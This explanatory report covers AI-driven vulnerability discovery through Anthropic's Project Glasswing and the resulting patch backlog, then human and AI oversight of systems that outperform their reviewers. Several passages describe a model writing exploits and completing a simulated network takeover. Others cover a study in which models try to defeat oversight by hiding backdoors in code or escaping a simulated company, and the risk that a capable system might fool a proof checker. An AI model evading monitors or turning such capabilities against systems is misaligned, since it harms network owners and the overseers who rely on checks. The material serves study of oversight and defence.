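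Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the error doesn't occur by accident. It had been in the code for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the error. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working attack. For 27 years, a more serious flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD had let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

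Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Researchers had tested Opus 4.6 on flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser, and it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

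Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's own judgement, and it did not test human experts on the same task under the same conditions. The age of the flaws is some evidence for the claim, since many people had reviewed the code, but it does not show how much time experts had spent on those particular lines.

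*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

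With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Restricted access

Anthropic held the model back because it believed that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This let them look for flaws in their own systems before similar models became widely available. Within about a month, the partners found more than 10,000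 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

A head start of this kind is less useful if attackers already have comparable tools. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust figures it won't explain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says part of the disagreement arose because there were two versions of the model. Some early comparisons used a version about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The restriction therefore probably delayed the hardest attacks more than the routine ones.

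The delay could not have lasted long in any case. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later exceeded that trend. In October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme that lets qualifying security professionals use its newest models with fewer restrictions.

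### The backlog as a queue

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects itself, and repairs fell far behind. By 22 May, according to company totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and the maintainers had patched 97.

This works like a queue. If *λ* reports arrive each day and maintainers complete *μ* repairs, the backlog *B* after *t* days is

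$$B(t) = B(0) + (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

Over roughly nine weeks, 1,596 reports arrived, about 25 a day, and maintainers made 97 known repairs, about 1.5 a day. The backlog therefore grew by 1,499. At 1.5 repairs a day, clearing it would take about 1,000 days even if no more reports came in, and maintainers would complete only 135 repairs within a 90-day deadline.

Publishing unfixed flaws on schedule would show attackers where to look, but keeping them secret removes the pressure on maintainers and leaves users unaware that they are exposed. In June, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten unpublished findings that had already passed the 90-day deadline and 168 more that soon would. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and exceptions to this deadline.

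The calculation oversimplifies the problem. Help Net Security describes all 1,596 reports as verified, but Anthropic had sent 1,129 straight to maintainers, at their request, without an outside check. Some of these were presumably false alarms that need no repair. Each project also has its own maintainers, so the reports don't form a single queue. Projects received fewer than six of the reports on average, but maintainers also receive reports from other people, many of them worthless. Several told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so some delay was inevitable at the start.

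By November, flaws were being patched faster than before, but still more slowly than they were being reported. Anthropic's public dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched ones on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Since May, there had been an average of about 21 new reports and 3.2 patches a day, so the backlog was still growing by about 18 a day and had reached 4,458. However, more than half of the reports had arrived since late August, and many of those were still within the 90 days.

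### Why the counts of repairs disagree

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, got a much lower number by counting the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. He found 202 when the dashboard showed 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). His November count was 217 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

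| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched (Anthropic's dashboard) | Marked fixed (Garrity's count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 27 (in June) |
| 26 August | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The ledger probably misses some fixes. By September, Anthropic had updated it only twice, and Garrity suspects that nobody reviews it carefully. Some maintainers also release a fix without publishing an advisory, which leaves Anthropic to search for the patch itself, so even the count of 629 patches may be too low. The count may still overstate safety, because it includes patches that maintainers have released but users haven't installed.

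These figures exclude repairs that companies make to their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says that business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those customers were working on their own code, so they did not have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report. This suggests that getting strangers to confirm and accept a repair takes longer than writing the patch.

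Possible flaws also wait for review before maintainers see them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966. They confirmed 94.2% of those as real, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had assessed by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

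Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that an early batch of five findings from Mythos contained one real vulnerability. By November he had received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Curl is one project, and the outside firms' reviews found far fewer false alarms, but not every report goes through those reviews. If a model produces a report in minutes and a maintainer needs an hour to reject it, false reports take time away from repairs.

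In October, Anthropic launched a standalone scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and sort the results themselves. This shortens Anthropic's queue, but Garrity objects that it shifts the work to the volunteers Glasswing had promised to help.

### The outages of November 2026

Fixing flaws faster is also risky, because a patch can break a working system. A stricter check on incoming data may reject data the system used to accept, and upgrading one component may force changes in several others. Companies test patches to catch these problems, but they tend to cut testing when patches pile up. According to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

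That month, a series of failures hit large organisations. On 12 November, Microsoft's email service and other office software went down for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries, and some British hospitals had to cancel operations and use paper records. Around the same time, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all takeoffs nationwide. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures over the following days.

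Some lists circulating online were longer. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* examined 13 reported faults and found that the organisations involved had confirmed nine. The other four were based on customers' complaints, and two of the banks named said their systems were running normally.

Several officials and experts blamed recent tech outages on the rush to patch vulnerabilities. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that companies' patching efforts sometimes caused short-term disruption. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that sells automated security testing, told Reuters (carried by The Business Times) that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" that the rush to patch was the cause but acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence, according to ABC News'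 *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

The organisations' own accounts give this theory only partial support:

| Organisation | Its explanation |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect, exposed by heavy traffic while some servers were down for maintenance |
| FAA | Equipment replacement that flooded an older system with data |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
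| Apple | An internal update |
| NSA | Routine maintenance |

The Microsoft failure is the best documented. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes how the defect made servers unresponsive under heavy load. The system then moved their traffic to other servers, which also became overloaded. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that the faulty change began rolling out in July and ran for more than three months without trouble. Tests missed the defect because they used older hardware and different traffic. There is little sign that a security patch rushed out in November caused the outage. The FAA was replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which is not a software patch.

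Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes, and that nothing so far indicated a link between them. His statement is compatible with Rubio's, since pressure to update old systems quickly could cause many unrelated faults. If it did, one might expect outages to have become more frequent. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) quotes Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose team compared the week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit". The comparison counts outages without considering their size, and it would miss a gradual increase over the year. It is plausible that rushed patching caused some of the outages, but so far it has not been established as the cause of any of the large ones.

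### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more from AI in the long run, though attackers may gain more at first. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random data until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them to find flaws early. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a skilled person must still turn a fuzzer's crash into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can do that step itself.

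Defenders do have advantages. They can scan new code before releasing it, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. They also don't have to fix everything immediately. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted about 100,000 vulnerabilities published in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. Help Net Security gives the example of a company that runs 1,200 copies of the web server nginx and learns of a critical flaw in it. After setting aside the copies that don't use the faulty feature or that outsiders can't reach, the company might have only three that need emergency repair.

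The 1.4% figure offers only limited reassurance because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and flaws that attackers will use later. More importantly, it comes from a period when writing an exploit usually took scarce expertise, so attackers had reason to concentrate on a few valuable flaws. If a model can write exploits with little effort, attackers can try many more flaws. This doesn't seem to have happened yet with the flaws from Glasswing, since Garrity finds that attackers are using almost none of the published ones. But a defender found those flaws first, and many were patched before publication.

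Timing currently favours attackers, because a model can write an exploit in one night, while a repair takes three to five months to reach a company's systems. Even releasing a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn flaws that are known but not yet widely patched into working exploits. When few people could write an exploit, companies were fairly safe spending weeks testing a patch, but they can no longer count on that.

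How dangerous the backlog is depends on whether attackers would find the same flaws, and an attacker with a comparable model probably would find many of them. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's November ledger, 1,654 were duplicates of its own findings, so repeated searches by similar models often find the same flaws. In at least 18 cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. The overlap between searches also makes each patch more valuable, because it is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. If every search found entirely different flaws, a few hundred patches would make little difference.

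The outcome depends heavily on how much repair work people can do. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but not for a maintainer's time. Anthropic has since begun working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process reports.

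Adding maintainers would not help with a flaw that none of them understood. Karas said he asked an AI system to take apart a web application, and the system gained the ability to run its own commands on the target computer. His three testers, with 60 years of combined experience, were still trying to work out how it did this.

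## Human review of systems that outperform the reviewer

A common safeguard against automated mistakes is a human in the loop, a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect. Radiologists confirm computer readings of scans, welfare officials confirm that flagged claims look fraudulent, and officers approve military targets that software recommends. This safeguard assumes that the reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones. A reviewer who performs worse than the machine may still catch some of its errors, but may also overrule it when it is right.

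### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer overturns wrong answers with probability *s* and right answers with probability *f*. Because there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one makes it right. The correct answers after review are the right ones that the reviewer left alone plus the wrong ones that the reviewer overturned:

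$$A = a(1-f) + (1-a)s$$

Compared with the system alone, review adds (1 − *a*)*s* and takes away *af*. It therefore improves accuracy only if

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Human review raises a system's accuracy only if the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, divided by the share of right answers the reviewer overturns, is greater than the number of right answers the system gives for each wrong one. At 80% accuracy, that number is 4, so the reviewer has four chances to introduce an error for each chance to correct one. At 95%, it is 19. A reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong answers and overturns 5% of right ones has a ratio of 12, which would raise accuracy in the first case and lower it in the second.

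| System's accuracy | Accuracy after review (*s* = 60%, *f* = 5%) | Review helps only if *f* is below (with *s* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 15% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 93.25% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 94.65% | 0.6% |

This reviewer starts to do more harm than good once the system's accuracy passes 12/13, or about 92%.

If a reviewer ignores the machine's answer and decides each case alone, the final accuracy is the reviewer's own, so the review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine. To improve on a more accurate machine, the reviewer has to know something about when it goes wrong and accept its answers the rest of the time.

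In the model, all errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true in practice. Correcting a wrong answer might do ten times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, for example if most wrong answers are missed tumours and most spoiled ones only lead to an unnecessary second scan. At 95% accuracy, the ratio the reviewer needs would then drop from 19 to 1.9, and the reviewer in the table would be well worth having.

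It also leaves out values and private information. No test can settle how much risk a patient should accept for a chance of a longer life, so accuracy doesn't cover that part of the decision. A doctor who has heard the patient mention an old operation may also correct an error that nobody could detect from the scan. Such knowledge raises *s* without raising *f*, and it is probably the best reason to keep a reviewer who generally performs worse than the machine.

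Finally, *s* and *f* will probably change as the system improves. The remaining errors tend to be the hard ones, which reviewers are less likely to notice. Right answers may also start to look wrong, as with the unfamiliar but better treatments that Manheim expects doctors to refuse. Both changes worsen the reviewer's ratio while the required ratio rises.

### Experiments on people and AI together

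The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

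People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so the people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. In most of the experiments that involved decisions, people received the AI's advice and made the final choice. This is close to review, though few of the participants had the training or the responsibility of a professional reviewer.

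*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 180 radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image. They concluded that unless these mistakes could be corrected, it would usually be better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to combine them.

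Language models produced a similar pattern at first. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone had a median score of about 92%. The researchers wrote careful instructions for the model when it worked alone, but the physicians had to work out how to use it themselves, so some of the gap may reflect inexperience with the tool rather than misplaced distrust.

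Later trials found that physicians can benefit more. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), the same group tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and follow-up. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and the model each assess the case, after which the model summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the model gave its opinion first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, but its lead over the two assisted groups was not statistically significant.

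Better working methods can therefore bring physicians up to about the model's level, but physicians using the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in any of these three trials. Written cases favour the model because they contain all the relevant facts, including those a physician would otherwise learn by examining the patient. The trials are therefore weak evidence about performance on a ward, where the physician may have information that the model was not given.

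### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In the formula, it lowers *s*. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Even a diligent reviewer can develop this bias, because trusting a machine that has been right hundreds of times is usually sensible, and checking every output as carefully as the first almost never finds an error.

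Experience offers some protection against following incorrect AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at all experience levels graded about 80% of the scans correctly. When the suggestions were incorrect, inexperienced radiologists graded only about 20% correctly, and very experienced radiologists about 45%.

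Training people to use AI is not enough to stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. One group received correct advice from a language model on all six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower, although they were free to ignore the advice. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the trial included so few physicians.

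A larger set of experiments used logic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Romero (2026) reports in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* that the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave recruited 1,372 people and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Participants consulted it on 54.4% of the trials in which it was right and 52.8% of those in which it was wrong. They could hardly have known whether the answer would be good before asking for it, though Romero finds the similar rates notable. Shaw and Nave report that accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided participants when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. They call the uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

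A reviewer who can't tell which of the machine's answers are wrong may trust it too much on some cases and too little on others, so these results need not conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists trusted the AI too little. For the same reason, warning reviewers to be more sceptical may not improve their decisions. Suppose a warning raises *s* from 30% to 60% and *f* from 2% to 5%. The reviewer catches twice as many errors, but the ratio of *s* to *f* falls from 15 to 12. If the system is 93% accurate, review breaks even at a ratio of about 13.3, so the warning would change the reviewer's effect from slightly helpful to slightly harmful.

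A heavy workload probably makes reviewers less reliable. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 1,500 US workers, in which people whose jobs involved a lot of overseeing AI reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people who did little of it. These figures are self-reported, and people with such jobs may differ in other ways. Reviewers who no longer do the task themselves may also lose the skill they need to judge it.

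### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, border control and medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

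These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them rejects 60% of false matches and 5% of true ones, and they judge independently. Together they reject 84% of false matches (1 − 0.4²) and about 10% of true ones (1 − 0.95²). They catch many more errors than one person would, but the ratio of the false-match rejection rate to the true-match rejection rate falls from 12 to about 8.6.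 This is a sensible trade if arresting the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. However, if both reviewers tend to accept the same convincing false matches, the second catches far fewer additional errors than calculated here.

Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors or overturn correct decisions. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms and argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. His more serious objection is that the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can point to the official who reviews its decisions, and the official then takes the blame for errors she had little chance of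 preventing. The Straits Times article describes the same danger using researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which means that the person absorbs the moral and legal impact of a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it. One way to collect that evidence is to plant known errors among a system's real outputs, then count how many of them reviewers catch (which measures *s*) and how many correct outputs they reject (which measures *f*). For systems that outperform experts, this method can't test whether reviewers catch kinds of error that no expert has recognised, because nobody can plant them. Green's criticism is strongest where review exists mainly to correct errors. A right to have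 a person reconsider a decision may still be valuable to someone who wants to explain her circumstances, even if it does not improve average accuracy.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a more demanding standard in a report published on 23 September 2026. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* gives the report's title as *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*. In a passage quoted by NDTV, the institute counts human control as meaningful only if the people in charge can judge the evidence on reliable grounds, question the choices put to them and impose a different one. A doctor who can reject a machine's diagnosis but has no way to judge it would not meet this standard, nor would an official who can see that a recommendation is wrong but has no time to arrange an alternative.

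The institute also identifies a critical threshold, reached when keeping meaningful human authority means accepting slower decisions or lower measured performance. The reviewer in the table reaches it at about 92% accuracy. Beyond that point, an organisation that keeps the reviewer's veto makes more errors than a competitor that drops it. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK parliament's upper house, lists such competitive pressure among the possible causes of "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight. An organisation might still reasonably keep the veto, for instance because a rare failure would be catastrophic or because it has no other way to hold anyone responsible.

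### Helping a weaker supervisor

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger system. Most rely on the observation that checking work can be easier than doing it. For example, someone who couldn't find a flaw in a long argument may recognise it once somebody points it out.

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges the exchange. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without help. A judge who lacks expertise, rather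 than access to a text, may be worse off, because a quotation from a proof or a laboratory report means little to someone who can't follow it.

In AI-assisted critique, a model lists possible faults in a piece of work and a person decides which are real. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people who read model-written critiques of summaries identified about 50% more flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that reviewers preferred code critiques from a model trained for the task to human ones in 63% of cases that involved naturally occurring errors. The models also invent faults, so the method can raise both *s* and *f*.

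Training strong models under weak supervision tries to remove the need for a competent judge. A weak supervisor labels examples, with mistakes, and a stronger model learns from them. If the strong model already has a good grasp of the task, it may pick up what the supervisor meant without copying all the mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

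$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization," a 2023 paper, used a model at about the level of GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise GPT-4. It measured how much of the gap between a weak supervisor's score and a strong model's best score the strong model closes when it learns from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 72% after learning from the supervisor's labels and 80% after learning from correct ones, the strong model has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60%. On language tasks, with a training method that encouraged the strong model to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to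 how companies train models. The measure also requires correct labels, which would not exist for a task that no human can do well.

Reviewers can also check a model's reasoning step by step instead of only its final answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work in which this considerably improved results in mathematics. It also cites 2024 research that found weak language models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but that this oversight fails if the gap in ability becomes too large.

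### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly this breakdown happens. They set language models against each other in four games, with one side as a "Guard" and the other as a "Houdini" that tried to defeat oversight. They used the results to rate each model in each role on the Elo scale used for chess, then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers.

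Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Three independent checks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time (0.8³). For each game, they calculated the best number of steps and estimated the chance of success when the strongest model was 400 Elo points above the first Guard. In chess, a player with that lead would be expected to score about 91%.

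| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so oversight by debate achieves almost nothing at this gap. Random play almost never wins in the other games. The estimates for all four games fall further at larger gaps.

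The details are somewhat more encouraging and suggest that people can design oversight tasks that favour the overseer. In Debate, better judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often mainly because more of their hidden changes worked, and the changes that worked were no harder to detect.

The percentages are too uncertain to apply to real systems. They come from lines fitted to the results of models available by early 2025, and the researchers told those models to deceive. A model that learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The Guards were also AI systems, so the study does not measure how well human reviewers would do. Its main contribution is a way to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap, and the direction of that change is more believable than the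 percentages.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, including in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the UK AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

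### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a remedy that works whether or not the supervisor is as capable as the system. If a proof is written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. In terms of the formula, an ideal checker rejects every invalid proof (*s* = 1) and no valid one (*f* = 0), so it helps no matter how accurate the author is.

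The older method relies on experts reading the argument. It worked quickly in 2018, when the distinguished mathematician Michael Atiyah claimed in a five-page paper to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who said the proof was incorrect or at best far from complete. Two years later, expert reading was not enough for a proof by Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he thought the theorem might be his most important so far and wrote, "Better be sure it's correct." Nobody else knew the field well enough to check it, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Volunteers translated the proof into Lean and confirmed it after about six months.

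Translating proofs into Lean code used to be the main obstacle to checking them by computer. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that translating a single page of a textbook proof could take days or weeks, even if Lean already had the necessary definitions. AI systems can now write the Lean code, and mathematicians have begun to treat a finished check as a condition for announcing a result. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster published three results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth, on equations related to those of fluid flow, because its check had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

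On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Someone still has to confirm what each Lean proof proves, but referees have to read the whole argument when a manuscript has no Lean proof, and the number of qualified referees has not increased.

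noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes three ways in which a proof that passes the kernel can still mislead. It may add an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. It may use a shortcut, such as a placeholder that marks a step as done when it isn't. Or the formal statement may differ from the conjecture in the title, which no program can detect, because a person has to read the statement and decide whether it expresses the intended idea.

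The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how mathematicians can deal with these problems. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number *s* (unrelated to the *s* for reviewers above) and returns another. In plain notation it reads:

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

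A number theorist can read that line and the definitions behind it, but nobody can read 17 million lines of proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, as part of the authors' work on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Levent Alpöge and Claude so had no opportunity to choose an easier version. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the proof addresses exactly this statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

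Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two checkers written independently of Lean also accepted the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one took about 28 minutes and the other just over three.

A capable system might also find and exploit a flaw in a checker, much as such systems find flaws in other software. Lean users had worried about this before. In a Lean community discussion (2025), one user recalled how quickly others had found ways to cheat a proposed blockchain system for verified Lean proofs. For the Riemann proof, the checkers worked on an inert export, a version of the proof without executable code that could interfere with them. Mint adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect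 proof. Fooling all the checkers at once would be very difficult, so it is reasonable to treat the result as correct.

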